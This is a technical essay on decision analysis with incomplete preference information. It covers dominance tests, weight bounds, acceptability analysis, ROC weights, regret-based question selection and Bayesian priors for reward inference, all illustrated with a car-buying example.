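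Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, illustrates the test with coins. One pile has 6 one-dollar, 4 fifty-cent and 2 ten-cent coins, and the other has 3, 5 and 1. The running totals of coins, from most to least valuable, are 6 against 3, 10 against 8, and 12 against 9. Someone who knew only the order of the coins' values could tell that the first pile was worth more, because its three extra dollar coins more than make up for having one fewer fifty-cent coin.

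For the cars, the test gives these results:

| Comparison | D₁ | D₂ | D₃ | D₄ | Smallest possible lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 3 over car 7 | 87 | 91 | 90 | 153 | 30.0 |
| Car 3 over car 8 | 84 | 78 | 106 | 169 | 35.3 |
| Car 2 over car 7 | 35 | 31 | 101 | 197 | 15.5 |
| Car 2 over car 8 | 32 | 18 | 117 | 213 | 9.0 |
| Car 3 over car 2 | 52 | 60 | −11 | −44 | −11.0 |

Cars 2 and 3 both dominate cars 7 and 8, so the buyer can eliminate cars 7 and 8. The buyer can't choose between cars 2 and 3 from the ranking alone, because the running totals for that pair change sign.

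The test extends to partial rankings. The analyst considers every group of attributes that includes everything ranked above any of its members, and adds up the differences within each group. None of these sums may be negative. If the buyer says only that A1 matters most, the groups are all those that include A1. The lowest sum for car 2 against car 8 is then 32 − 14 = 18, and the lowest sums in the other three comparisons with cars 7 and 8 are also positive. Naming the top attribute therefore eliminates the same two cars as the full ranking, with 2.0 bits of information instead of 4.6.

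An answer that gives more bits of information can eliminate fewer cars. Baucells, Carrasco and Hogarth (2005), in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-attribute Choice*, consider a person who cannot order the top few attributes but can rank the rest below them. To dominate another option, an option must score at least as high on each of the top attributes, and the running total of its score differences must stay non-negative as each lower attribute is added. Suppose the buyer places A1 and A2, in no particular order, above A3, and A3 above A4. This gives 3.6 bits, but car 8 is not eliminated because A2 might have all the weight and car 8 has the highest score on it.

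The test also assumes an additive model, because only a linear value function guarantees that the option with the higher running totals is better. *Cumulative dominance in multi-attribute choice* examines what happens without that assumption.

### Bounds on weights and ratios

The analyst can use the weights at which the minimum occurs to choose the next question. Car 3 fails to dominate car 2 mainly because A1 might have only a quarter of the weight, so the natural question is how low that weight could be. If the buyer says A1 has at least 40% of the weight, car 3's smallest lead rises from −11 to +1.6, at the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), and car 3 dominates. Any lower bound above 38.1% would be enough.

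If the buyer gives only a separate range for each weight, a simple allocation procedure solves the program. Suppose the ranges are 30% to 50% for A1 and for A2, 5% to 20% for A3, and 5% to 15% for A4. To find car 3's smallest lead over car 2:

1. Give every attribute its lower bound. This uses 70% of the weight.
2. Give the remaining 30% to the attributes in order of car 3's score difference, starting with the worst, and fill each to its upper bound. A3 (−71) takes 15 percentage points and A4 (−33) takes 10.
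3. The last 5 go to A2 (+8), because car 3's difference on A1 (+52) is larger.

The resulting weights are (0.30, 0.35, 0.20, 0.15), at which car 3 trails by 0.75 points. No other allocation is worse for car 3, because moving weight to an attribute with a larger difference reduces its deficit. The ranges alone therefore do not determine the choice.

But these weights put A2 above A1, which the ranking forbids. When the analyst imposes both the ranges and the ranking, the smallest lead is +0.35, at (0.325, 0.325, 0.20, 0.15), so car 3 dominates. Neither the ranges nor the ranking is enough to establish this alone. The allocation procedure cannot handle both together, so the analyst needs a general linear program.

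Ratio bounds are easiest to check if the person compares every attribute with the same one. Suppose A2 has at least half the weight of A1, while A3 and A4 each have at most half. Since only relative weights matter, the analyst can set A1's weight to 1 and give the others whichever limit is worst for car 3. Even then, the sum is positive (52 + 8/2 − 71/2 − 33/2 = 4), so car 3 dominates.

The running-total test needs only a small change when a ranking includes ratios. If an attribute has at least r times the weight of the next, the analyst multiplies the running total by r before adding the next difference. If the buyer also says that A2 matters at least twice as much as A3, the totals for car 3 over car 2 become 52, 60, 2 × 60 − 71 = 49, and 16. None is negative, so car 3 dominates here too.

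Salo and Hämäläinen built two methods around ratio statements. In PAIRS (1992), the person gives a lower and an upper limit for the ratio of two weights, and the software solves linear programs to find which options dominate others. PRIME (2001) also covers uncertain scores. Multiplying unknown weights by unknown scores would make the program nonlinear, so PRIME treats each product as a single unknown. Sarabando and Dias, in *Simple procedures of choice in multicriteria problems without precise information*, mention related programs by Park, Kim and colleagues for imprecise weights, imprecise scores or both.

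The following table compares the answers by how much they say about the weights and what they do to the choice.

| What the buyer has said | Bits | Car 3's lead over car 2 | Cars left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions only | 0 | −71 to 52 | 2, 3, 7, 8 |
| A1 matters most | 2.0 | −17.3 to 52 | 2, 3 |
| A1 and A2 above A3, A3 above A4 | 3.6 | −11 to 52 | 2, 3, 8 |
| Full ranking | 4.6 | −11 to 52 | 2, 3 |
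| Ranking, and A1 has at least 40% | 4.9 | 1.6 to 52 | 3 |
| Ranking, and A1 has at most half | 5.6 | −11 to 30 | 2, 3 |
| Ranking, and A2 at least twice A3 | 5.9 | 2.7 to 52 | 3 |

Saying that A1 has at most half the weight greatly reduces the uncertainty about A1 but does not help the buyer choose, because it excludes only weights under which car 3 wins easily and keeps the equal weights, under which car 2 wins. The 40% bound removes less than a fifth of the ranking set, a reduction of only 0.3 bits, but the removed part contains every weight vector that favours car 2.

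### Comparing the worst value with the best

A stricter test compares each option's range of possible values. Option a passes against option b if a's lowest value over the feasible weight set is higher than b's highest. An option that passes also dominates in the ordinary sense, but an option can dominate without passing because a's lowest value and b's highest may occur under different weights.

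Under the buyer's ranking, car 2 is worth between 37 and 77.25 points, and car 8 is worth between 5 and 48. Car 2 fails the stricter test because these ranges overlap. However, it is at least 9 points ahead under every feasible weight vector. Car 2 is worth 37 only when A1 has all the weight, and car 8 is then worth 5. Car 8 is worth 48 when A1 and A2 share the weight equally, and car 2 is then worth 57.

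The difference between the tests is sometimes small. To show that car 3 beats car 2, the pairwise test needs A1 to have more than 38.1% of the weight, and the stricter one needs more than 39.7%.

The stricter test takes less computing because it needs two programs per option instead of one per ordered pair. For 100 options, that is 200 programs instead of 9,900. It also lets the analyst show each option as a bar on a chart. But a buyer who sees two bars overlap may wrongly conclude that either option could be better, so the analyst should run the pairwise test on any options whose bars overlap.

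### Undominated options that are never best

An option is potentially optimal if at least one feasible weight vector makes it best or tied for best. Hazen studied this idea alongside dominance in 1986, as did Athanassopoulos and Podinovski in 1997. Sarabando and Dias (2009), in *Multiattribute Choice With Ordinal Information*, describe both as ways to screen a list before choosing. Potential optimality is harder to meet than non-dominance, because an option can lose to some rival under every feasible weight vector even if no single rival beats it under all of them.

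Suppose the buyer finds a ninth car with scores of 60, 80, 60 and 75. Neither car 2 nor car 3 dominates it, because car 3's running totals against it are 29, 34, 2 and −10, and car 2's first total is −23. But the average scores of cars 2 and 3 are 63, 81, 63.5 and 79.5, which are higher than the ninth car's on every attribute. So under any weights, the ninth car is worth less than the average of the other two, and therefore less than the better of them.

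One linear program per option can detect such cases. The analyst finds the feasible weights that maximise t, the option's smallest lead over any rival. If the largest possible t is negative, the option is never best. For the ninth car under the buyer's ranking, the largest t is −2.4, so even the most favourable weights leave the car 2.4 points behind the leader. By the duality theorem of linear programming, an option is never best exactly when some mixture of its rivals beats it under every feasible weight vector. Here, an equal mixture of cars 2 and 3 beats the ninth car under all such weights.

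Removing these options is safe only if the aim is to find the best one. Under the buyer's true weights, the ninth car scores 69.5 points, behind car 3 at 78.7 but ahead of car 2 at 65.1. If car 3 had already been sold, the ninth car would be the right choice, even though car 2 is potentially optimal among the three and the ninth car is not. A compromise can also be sensible for someone who has to choose while the weights are still uncertain.

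### How often dominance settles a choice

Whether it is worth asking which attributes matter more depends on how many pairs of options can be ranked using the answer. Baucells and colleagues study this for yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a job candidate speaks a given language. In the simplest version of their model, every option has each attribute with the same probability, independently of its other attributes.

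For two options and a probability of one half, the formula for simple dominance reduces to 2(3/4)ⁿ − (1/2)ⁿ. With a ranking, each step of the running total is up, down or level with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Counting the paths that never change sign gives 2·C(2n + 1, n)/4ⁿ − (1/2)ⁿ, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. For continuous scores with independent, identically distributed differences, the share of pairs settled is 2/2ⁿ for simple dominance and, by Sparre Andersen's theorem on random walks, 2·C(2n, n)/4ⁿ for a ranking. The table shows the share of pairs that each kind of information settles, including pairs that tie on every attribute.

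| Attributes | Yes-or-no, directions only | Yes-or-no, ranking | Continuous, directions only | Continuous, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72% | 97% | 25% | 63% |
| 5 | 44% | 87% | 6% | 49% |
| 10 | 11% | 67% | 0.2% | 35% |

Dominance becomes rarer as attributes are added, but much more slowly when the person has ranked them by importance. With continuous scores, if only the better direction on each attribute is known, each extra attribute halves the rate of dominance. With a ranking, the rate falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of attributes, so it takes about four times as many attributes to halve it. With three yes-or-no attributes, a ranking leaves only one pair of profiles unordered, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), where one option has the most important feature and the other has the remaining two.

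Dominance settles a choice only when one option dominates all the others. In the model with yes-or-no attributes, Baucells and colleagues find that the probability of this first falls and then rises as the number of options grows. It rises because a longer list is more likely to include an option that has every attribute. With five attributes and ten options, simple dominance yields a winner 27% of the time, almost always because an option has all five attributes. Cumulative dominance is more common at every size they tested, up to ten options and ten attributes. It is nearly certain when options have each attribute with a probability of 0.8.

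When scores are continuous, dominance checks usually leave several options. For 15 options with independent, uniformly distributed scores on two attributes, simple dominance leaves 3.3 options on average, and knowing the ranking of the weights reduces this to about 2.0. More options remain as attributes are added; with simple dominance, the average rises to 9.1 for four attributes and 11.3 for five.

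### Real data sets

Şimşek measured the rates in 51 data sets from fields including biology, business, medicine and sport, with 3 to 21 attributes each. Şimşek rescaled every attribute to run from 0 to 1, then took the direction and order of the weights from a regression. A second version of the data replaced each numerical attribute with a high or low value, split at the median.

| Data | Simple dominance, mean (range) | Cumulative dominance, mean (range) |
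|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 25% (0% to 91%) | 58% (11% to 94%) |
| High or low only | 51% (7% to 100%) | 87% (61% to 100%) |

On these averages, knowing the order of the weights is enough to decide about 44% of the pairs that their directions alone leave open in the original data, and about 73% in the high-or-low version. The median split makes dominance easier to establish by turning many differences into ties, but it also discards information. The regression correctly identified the better of two objects 79% of the time with the original scores and 74% with the simplified ones.

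The rates for the original scores are high for data sets with up to 21 attributes, whereas independent continuous attributes would produce similar rates only with three. Positive correlations between attributes probably explain part of the difference. Many of the data sets also contained some yes-or-no attributes. The regression method may raise the rates too, because its penalty on large weights can set some weights to zero, and an attribute with no weight cannot prevent dominance. The regression weights also predict an outcome, such as the return on a house, and people's preferences may be spread over more attributes.

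Şimşek also tests a looser criterion, which accepts an option if it would win with at least 99% probability when the weighted differences have random sizes. This raises the average share of pairs decided from a ranking to 74% with the original scores and 92% with the simplified ones. The criterion is stricter than necessary, because the printed variance for p differences in favour and n against is (p² + n²)/12, while independent terms would give (p + n)/12. In the paper's motivating example, with nine attributes in favour and one against, the probability of winning is 94% under the printed formula but over 99.9% under the corrected one.

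### The effect of negative correlation

These averages come from all pairs in a data set, including many that nobody would consider for a shortlist. Stillwell and Edwards pointed out that correlations between attributes tend to be negative among undominated options. Baucells and colleagues modelled only zero and positive correlations and left negative ones to later work. In their model, a strong positive correlation made cumulative dominance almost certain.

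With two attributes, if neither option dominates the other, one is better on the first attribute and the other on the second. The ranking of the attributes determines which option is better when the difference on the more important attribute is larger. If both differences have the same distribution and neither tends to be larger, this happens half the time, however negatively the attributes are correlated.

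Negative correlation between attributes makes dominance less common, especially when there are many attributes. The most negative correlation that every pair of n attributes can share is −1/(n − 1). Near that limit, the score differences between any two options add up to almost zero, so they cannot all favour the same option, and simple dominance almost never occurs. For normally distributed scores, the share of pairs that a ranking of the weights settles falls to 1/n. That is 25% with four attributes and 10% with ten, compared with 55% and 35% when the attributes are independent.

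The ranking settles four of the six pairs among the four cars, which is more than this limit suggests. It leaves open car 7 against car 8, which does not matter, and car 2 against car 3, which is the choice the buyer has to make. An analyst with a shortlist of undominated options should expect the ranking to leave such a choice open and plan to ask for a bound or two afterwards.

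## Choosing among the options that dominance leaves

Under the buyer's ranking, neither car 2 nor car 3 dominates the other. The buyer can either answer another question about the weights or use a decision rule to choose now. Some rules use only the best and worst cases over the feasible weight set. Others average over the set, which requires a prior.

### Rules based on best and worst cases

- Maximin picks the option with the highest minimum value.
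- Maximax picks the option with the highest maximum value.
- The central value rule picks the option with the highest midpoint between its minimum and maximum.
- Minimax regret picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most by which any rival could lead it under a feasible weight vector.

The linear programs for the dominance check already give the regrets. At worst, car 3 scores 11 points below car 2, so its maximum regret is 11. Car 2's maximum regret is 52. The table also includes the ninth car from the dominance check, which scores 60, 80, 60 and 75 and is not the best car under any weights.

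| | Values, directions only | Midpoint | Maximum regret | Values, with the ranking | Midpoint | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 2 | 37 to 99 | 68 | 52 | 37 to 77.25 | 57.1 | 52 |
| Car 3 | 28 to 89 | 58.5 | 71 | 66.25 to 89 | 77.6 | 11 |
| Ninth car | 60 to 80 | 70 | 39 | 60 to 70 | 65 | 29 |

With the ranking, all four rules select car 3. Without it, maximax selects car 2 and the other three select the ninth car. The ninth car is a reasonable choice for a buyer who wants to avoid a bad outcome, since it is never far behind the best car, though never first.

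Maximin, maximax and central value compare values that may occur under different weights, so they depend on where each attribute's scale has its zero. Suppose the analyst adds 40 points to every car's A1 score. The difference in value between any two cars stays the same under any given weights, so regrets do not change. But under the ranking, car 3's minimum rises from 66.25 to 76.25 while the ninth car's rises from 60 to 78.75, so maximin switches to the ninth car.

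Minimax regret has a different problem. Removing a rejected option can change which option it selects. With directions only, it selects the ninth car. If someone else buys car 3, car 2's maximum regret falls from 52 to 23, while the ninth car's stays at 39, so the rule now selects car 2. This is less strange than it sounds, because car 2's maximum regret of 52 came from the comparison with car 3. But it means the analyst should settle the list of available options before computing regrets.

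### How often each option wins

Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998) introduced stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis (SMAA), a method for groups whose members need not state any preferences. A program draws many weight vectors from the feasible set and records which option ranks first under each. An option's acceptability index is the share of draws in which it ranks first. Its central weight vector is the average of the weights in those draws, and represents the preferences of a typical person who would choose that option. If the scores are also uncertain, the program draws them from probability distributions.

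When only the attributes' directions are known, car 2 wins for about 70% of weight vectors and car 3 for about 30%. Car 2's central weight vector is (0.16, 0.23, 0.31, 0.29) and car 3's is (0.45, 0.29, 0.11, 0.15). A buyer who cannot state weights may still recognise car 3's vector as closer to their own view.

For two options, an exact formula replaces the sampling. Let dₖ be the first option's lead at the k-th corner of a feasible set with n corners, where n is also the number of attributes. With uniform weights and distinct differences, the first option wins in a share

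Σ dₖⁿ⁻¹ / Πⱼ≠ₖ (dₖ − dⱼ)

of cases, with the sum running over the corners where dₖ is positive. With two attributes, the lead is evenly spread between d₂ and d₁. If d₁ is positive and d₂ negative, the formula gives d₁/(d₁ − d₂), the positive part of that interval.

With directions only, car 3's leads over car 2 at the corners are 52, 8, −71 and −33. The winning share is

52³/(44 × 123 × 85) − 8³/(44 × 79 × 41) = 0.306 − 0.004 = 0.302.

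Under the ranking, the corner leads are 52, 30, −3.67 and −11, which gives

52³/(22 × 55.67 × 63) − 30³/(22 × 33.67 × 41) = 1.822 − 0.889 = 0.933.

The ranking raises car 3's share from about 30% to about 93%. With many attributes, the terms can become very large and nearly cancel, so sampling is safer. The standard error of a share near 93% is about 0.25 percentage points with 10,000 independent draws.

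The larger uncertainty comes from the prior. With normalised ratings, car 3's share is 22% without the ranking and 75% with it. The uniform prior also depends on how the analyst divides the attributes. Splitting A3 into two attributes with identical scores raises their combined average weight from 25% to 40% and lowers car 3's share without the ranking from 30% to 13%. The split does not change the buyer's preferences, so "wins for 30% of weights" does not mean a 30% probability that car 3 is right for this buyer.

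A winning share also doesn't measure the size of each win or how well an option does when it loses. Lahdelma and Salminen's extension, *SMAA-2* (2001), calculates how often an option takes each rank. The table gives these frequencies for three of the cars, using directions only.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 2 | 70% | 8% | 22% |
| Car 3 | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Ninth car | 0% | 82% | 18% |

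Car 9 ranks first least often of the three cars, but its average value under uniform weights is 68.75 points, compared with 66.25 for car 3. The full set of ranks shows that car 9 is a compromise, though the buyer still needs the regrets to see how much value they could lose by choosing each car.

### Comparing the rules with ROC weights

Sarabando and Dias tested the rules in simulated decisions with 5 to 15 attributes and 5 to 50 options, generating 5,000 problems of each size. When the ranking of the weights was known, rank-order centroid (ROC) weights identified the right option in 81% of cases on average, compared with 67% for maximin, 64% for minimax regret and 63% for central value. They left out maximax because it was consistently worse. Adding options lowered every hit rate, but ROC's fell less steeply. Adding attributes slightly raised ROC's hit rate and lowered the other three.

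One likely reason is that ROC weights average all the corners of the ranking set, while the other rules rely on a few extreme ones. With ten attributes and a uniform prior, the top weight averages 0.29, so a corner that puts all the weight on A1 is far from typical. ROC also had an advantage in this test because the true weights came from that prior. Hit rates are also an odd way to judge minimax regret, which by definition minimizes the largest possible loss.

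Sarabando and Dias point out that ROC has a drawback: it does not show how much value the choice could lose. They suggest two ways to set a tolerance for this loss. The first is to look for quasi-optimal options, whose maximum regret is within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 10% of the scale, 17% to 44% of problems had one or two such options, and these included the best option more than 90% of the time. If no option qualifies, the analyst can drop any option that could lose to another by more than the tolerance but could never beat it by that much. Occasionally the comparisons form a cycle and this test removes every option. At a tolerance of 10 points, Car 3 is not quasi-optimal, because its maximum regret is 11.

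ROC weights worked well for making a shortlist without a tolerance. The best option ranked in the top two in about 90% of the simulated decisions and in the top three in about 95%.

Lakmayer and Danielson report that linear programming performed poorly compared with surrogate weights, and worse than previously thought. The method they tested finds the highest value each option can reach with weights that fit the ranking, then picks the option with the largest such value. This is the maximax rule, so their result agrees with Sarabando and Dias's. The result is not evidence against dominance checks, which also use linear programming but compare both options under the same weights. A dominance check can leave two options unranked, but it cannot rank the worse one higher if the weight ranking and scores are right.

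### Dominance-intensity measures

Another approach scores each option using the results of the pairwise dominance checks. Ahn and Park (2008), in *Comparing methods for multiattribute decision making with ordinal weights*, proposed several ways to do this. The simplest adds up an option's smallest possible lead over each rival. Under the ranking, car 3's total is −11 + 30 + 35.3 = 54.3 and car 2's is −52 + 15.5 + 9 = −27.5. Cars 7 and 8 affect both totals even though the buyer has already eliminated them.

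Jiménez-Martín, Mateos and Fernández del Pozo (2016) review later versions in *Dominance Measuring Methods for the Selection of Cleaning Services*. One, DIM2, scores an option against another by the fraction of the interval of possible leads that lies above zero. Car 3's lead over car 2 runs from −11 to 52, so its score is 52/63 = 0.83. This would be its winning share if every lead in the interval were equally likely, but under uniform weights that share is 0.93. DIM2 also gives the same score to an interval from −1.1 to 5.2, although the leads are only a tenth as large. Another version, DIM3, therefore accounts for the interval's distance from zero.

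In Ahn and Park's simulations, surrogate weights were better than their own procedures at both finding the best option and ranking all the options. Jiménez-Martín and colleagues later reported no significant difference between the hit rates of DIM2 and ROC. However, *A new dominance intensity method to deal with ordinal information*, by Aguayo, Mateos and Jiménez-Martín, gives the rank-reciprocal formula under the name ROC. If the group's simulations used that formula, DIM2 matched the hit rate of rank-reciprocal weights, not ROC weights.

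Both groups recommend intensity measures for cases that go beyond a plain ranking, because the measures work with any linear constraints on the weights. Jiménez-Martín and colleagues describe a European underground railway company choosing a cleaning contractor. Its managers found it hard to give trade-off weights and to rate the offers on subjective attributes, and said they would be more comfortable with rankings. But the mean of the feasible weights also works with any linear constraints when estimated by sampling, and it minimises expected regret under a uniform prior. Intensity scores have no comparable justification, so analysts have little reason to prefer them when sampling is possible.

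### Which question to ask next

The analyst can ask for more information instead of applying a rule to the remaining options. Sarabando and Dias describe an interactive process by White and Holloway that aims to eventually identify the preferred option, with each response determining the next question. However, *Comparative analysis of multiattribute decision aids with ordinal preferences on attribute weights* notes that narrowing the feasible weights through questions sometimes fails to identify a single best option.

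The analyst can choose a question by working out what would follow from each possible answer. The table shows the results for four questions the analyst could ask after the buyer gives the ranking. The chance of "yes" assumes that the weights are uniformly distributed over the ranking set, and each regret is for the car that minimax regret would choose after that answer.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Maximum regret after "yes" | Maximum regret after "no" |
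|---|---|---|---|
| Does A1 have at least half the weight? | 50% | 0 (car 3) | 11 (car 3) |
| Does A2 matter at least twice as much as A3? | 40% | 0 (car 3) | 11 (car 3) |
| Does A1 have at least 40% of the weight? | 82% | 0 (car 3) | 11 (car 3) |
| Does A1 have at least a third of the weight? | 96% | 4.0 (car 3) | 2.7 (car 2) |

The best question depends on the aim. The first question gives the most information about the weights, exactly one bit, but has only an even chance of settling the choice. Of the four questions, the one about 40% is the most likely to settle it. The last question is the only one that guarantees a lower maximum regret, although it never proves that either car dominates and its answer is almost certain in advance. If that answer is "no", the analyst should recommend car 2.

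Few people can say whether an attribute has a third of the total weight, so the analyst can ask about concrete improvements instead. A buyer who would rather gain 100 points on A1 than 50 points on each of the other three attributes gives A1 at least a third of the weight. For the 40% question, the analyst replaces the 50 points with about 67. Under the buyer's true weights, the answer to both questions is yes.

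In the 2000s, Craig Boutilier and colleagues developed a method of eliciting utilities based on minimax regret. It recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret and finds the rival and the utilities that produce this regret. It then asks about a quantity that affects this comparison, and repeats the process until the regret is small enough. For the cars, the recommendation is car 3, the rival is car 2, and the regret of 11 occurs at equal weights. A1's weight can vary by 0.75 and these two cars differ by 52 points on A1, so uncertainty about this weight can shift the difference between their overall scores by up to 39 points. The next largest figure is about 24, for A3, so A1's weight is the natural one to ask about. The choice of cut-off also matters, because asking whether A1's weight exceeds 62.5%, the midpoint of its range, would leave the regret at 11 if the answer were "no".

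Two answers may together settle a choice that neither settles alone, as the ranges and the ranking did in the earlier dominance check. Choosing one question at a time can miss such pairs. Looking several questions ahead avoids this, but the number of possible answer sequences grows quickly with each question added.

### When to stop

The buyer can stop when the remaining regret is too small to justify another question. The analyst can help judge this by converting the regret into a loss on a single attribute. At equal weights, losing 11 points of value is as bad as losing 44 points on A1, a loss most buyers would probably care about. A buyer who wants a guarantee should therefore keep answering questions.

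Someone who is content with a good average result can stop after the ranking, because car 3's expected regret is below one point under both uniform weights and normalised ratings. Asking more about the weights would improve the result by less than one point on average, since even knowing them exactly would only remove that regret.

### Robustness to uncertain scores and rankings

All these calculations treat the scores and the ranking as correct. Preference-robust methods relax this assumption by looking for choices that perform well across a set of plausible scoring functions. Wang (2024), in *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information*, does this in two stages. The first finds the worst-case scoring functions that fit what people have said, and the second optimises the weights while allowing for limited errors in the rankings. Wang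 illustrates the method by choosing emergency suppliers for a severe rainstorm in Zhengzhou, China.

The first stage assumes that higher levels of an attribute are better but that each further improvement adds no more value than the last. If the worst level scores 0 and the best 100, the lowest possible scoring function is a straight line, so a level halfway along the scale scores at least 50. If the buyer also says that a level a quarter of the way along scores 40, the halfway level must score at least 60, because the lowest function now runs in a straight line from that point to the top.

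The lowest scoring function, the straight line, gives the minimum value of each option but not the smallest lead of one option over another. Under the straight line, a level 90% of the way along the scale scores 40 points more than the halfway level. If value rises steeply at first and then levels off, that lead could be close to zero. An analyst who wants to limit regret therefore has to look for the worst scoring function separately for each pair of options, just as the dominance check looks for the worst weights for each pair.

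## Signs, orders and sparsity as priors in Bayesian reward inference

A decision analyst has only the buyer's answers, but a system that learns a reward function usually also has behaviour, such as demonstrations of a task or choices between two trajectories. Bayesian reward inference offers a way to combine the two. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the reward weights θ before any behaviour is observed, and answers about importance can shape that prior.

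### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's actions. Many reward functions usually explain the same actions, so Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign a probability to each of them instead of picking one. By Bayes' rule,

P(θ | data) ∝ P(data | θ) × P(θ).

The left side is the posterior, the updated distribution. The likelihood, P(data | θ), is the probability of the observed behaviour if θ were the true weights. In their model, an expert in state s takes action a with probability proportional to exp(α·Q*(s, a)), where Q* is the total discounted reward from taking a and then acting optimally, and α measures how reliably the expert chooses good actions. When the data are choices between two trajectories A and B, the usual likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the person prefers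 A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ·(φ(A) − φ(B)))).

Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy is the one that is optimal for the posterior mean reward. This holds because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards, so its expected value equals its value under the mean reward. They claim the result for every way of combining losses across states, but their proof covers only the plain sum.

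Because of this result, the prior mean matters a great deal when data are scarce. If the prior is symmetric around zero, the mean reward is zero everywhere, so no behaviour looks better than any other before the first observation. A few answers about the signs of the weights are enough to make some behaviours look better than others.

### What signs and orders do to the prior

Suppose a weight has a standard normal prior and the person says that more of the feature is better. The negative half of the distribution disappears and the density of the positive half doubles, which gives a half-normal distribution with mean √(2/π) = 0.80 and standard deviation √(1 − 2/π) = 0.60. If two trajectories differ by one unit on this feature and are equal on all others, the predicted chance that the person prefers the one with more of it rises from 50% to 67%.

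When the sign of every feature's weight is known, each weight has a mean of 0.80 or −0.80, so the mean reward weights the features equally per unit of measurement. The designer therefore has to scale each feature by its swing first, as with any other answer about importance.

A ranking restricts θ to a cone, a set that contains every positive multiple of each of its members. If the person states the signs of four features and ranks their weights by magnitude, the expected magnitudes under the normal prior are 1.46, 0.91, 0.55 and 0.26. Dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.46, 0.29, 0.17 and 0.08, which would put car 3 ahead of car 2 by 11.1 points. With a Laplace prior, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, the same answers give exactly the rank-order centroid (ROC) weights and a lead of 16.8 points.

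Programmers often turn an order into signs, which are easier to handle. They write the smallest weight as a step δ₄, the next as δ₃ + δ₄, and so on, and require every step to be positive. This keeps the same constraint but may change the prior. If the four steps have identical half-normal priors, the expected weights are in the proportions 4, 3, 2 and 1, which are rank-sum weights. Someone who uses this coding for convenience and puts a standard prior on the steps therefore also chooses flatter weights, perhaps without noticing.

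### Equal weights as an extreme prior

Tallying, a rule that counts how many cues favour each option and ignores their strength, sometimes predicts better than regression. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, derive tallying from a sign prior. They give each regression weight a half-normal prior with a known sign and scale η, then let η shrink towards zero.

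As η shrinks, the prior confines the weights to a region so small that the likelihood barely varies across it, leaving the data almost no influence. Each weight's posterior mean, divided by η, approaches √(2/π) in its stated direction. Only relative weights affect a choice, so the model ends up counting cues. A very large η instead gives a regression that respects the signs and otherwise follows the data. Parpart and colleagues also find that a Laplace prior with known signs leads to tallying in the limit, although people usually associate that prior with picking a few cues.

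They tested the whole range of η on 20 data sets that earlier researchers had used to compare heuristics with regression. A prior of intermediate strength predicted best in every data set and at every training size. This is partly expected, since the best of many settings will often beat the two extremes, and someone facing a new problem has to choose η without seeing the test results. When the signs were known, regression beat tallying overall. The familiar advantage of crude rules appeared only when both methods had to learn the signs from the data. Much of what a person can contribute may therefore lie in the signs, at least when there are enough data to estimate the magnitudes. However, the simulations took the signs as given, so they don't show how much a wrong sign would worsen predictions.

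*Robust priors for regularized regression* describes a softer alternative that pulls the weights towards the solution of a heuristic such as tallying, instead of towards zero. The strength of the pull is adjustable, and the prior doesn't rule out any weights.

### Order constraints in market research

Market researchers used such priors well before reward-learning researchers did. In conjoint analysis, they infer how much people value each level of a product attribute from ratings of whole products or choices between them. They often know the order of the levels in advance. For example, almost everyone prefers a lower price if nothing else changes. Allenby, Arora and Ginter (1995) put this order into a Bayesian prior in *Incorporating Prior Knowledge into the Analysis of Conjoint Studies*. Their estimates were more plausible and predicted better than estimates made without prior information,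 and they also predicted better than those from traditional methods.

An example in *The MCMC Procedure*, a SAS software manual, combines an order constraint with a sign constraint. The values of three price bands must fall as the price rises, and the value of a counterbalanced engine must be positive. The prior is a multivariate normal distribution truncated to the region where both constraints hold.

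These orders compare levels of a single attribute, so they are closer to a sign answer ("cheaper is better") than to the buyer's ranking of attributes. They also come from the researcher's general knowledge, not from the respondents. Sawtooth Software's *Using Constraints in CVA/HB* warns that the program applies the same constraints to every respondent, and recommends them only for attributes such as price or speed, where the preferred direction is obvious.

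*Summary of Van Horn's Comparison of Utility Constraint Methods for CBC* (Orme, 2024) reports that Sawtooth's customers used constraints in 30% of their choice-based studies over a year. Sawtooth, where Orme works, had hired the statistician Kevin Van Horn to compare its constraint method with six others. The comparison used data from 600 respondents choosing cruises and constrained the order of price levels. All seven methods had a typical error between 0.0353 and 0.0361 when predicting the choice shares of 600 other people. This comparison can't show whether constraints help, because every method used them.

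The similar predictions suggest that the exact form of the prior mattered little. One method makes a weight positive by exponentiating an unconstrained number, so the weight is never zero. Another replaces negative numbers with zero, so if the unconstrained number is distributed symmetrically around zero, half of the prior probability is at exactly zero. These priors probably gave similar predictions because there were plenty of data. The choice of prior would matter more for a robot that has asked only five questions.

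### Believing in sparsity and being told what matters

Laplace, horseshoe and spike-and-slab priors all express the belief that most weights are zero or close to it, in somewhat different ways:

- A Laplace prior has a sharp peak at zero. The single most probable weight vector often contains exact zeros, but the posterior mean does not. Large weights shrink too. If noisy data with standard deviation 1 suggest a weight of 5, a Laplace prior of scale 1 moves the most probable value to 4.
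- A horseshoe prior gives each weight its own random scale, with heavy tails. Small weights shrink strongly towards zero and large ones hardly at all.
- A spike-and-slab prior sets a weight to exactly zero with some probability and otherwise draws it from a broad distribution. The probability that a weight is not zero is its inclusion probability.

Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Gaussian or Laplace prior for problems in which most states carry negligible reward. Only the Laplace is a sparsity prior, because it makes the weights (1, 0) more likely than (0.71, 0.71), while a Gaussian makes them equally likely. Ramachandran and Amir also show that an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell (2000) is equivalent to finding the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, provided that the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that Ng and Russell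 penalised the sum of the absolute rewards so that only a few states would have nonzero reward.

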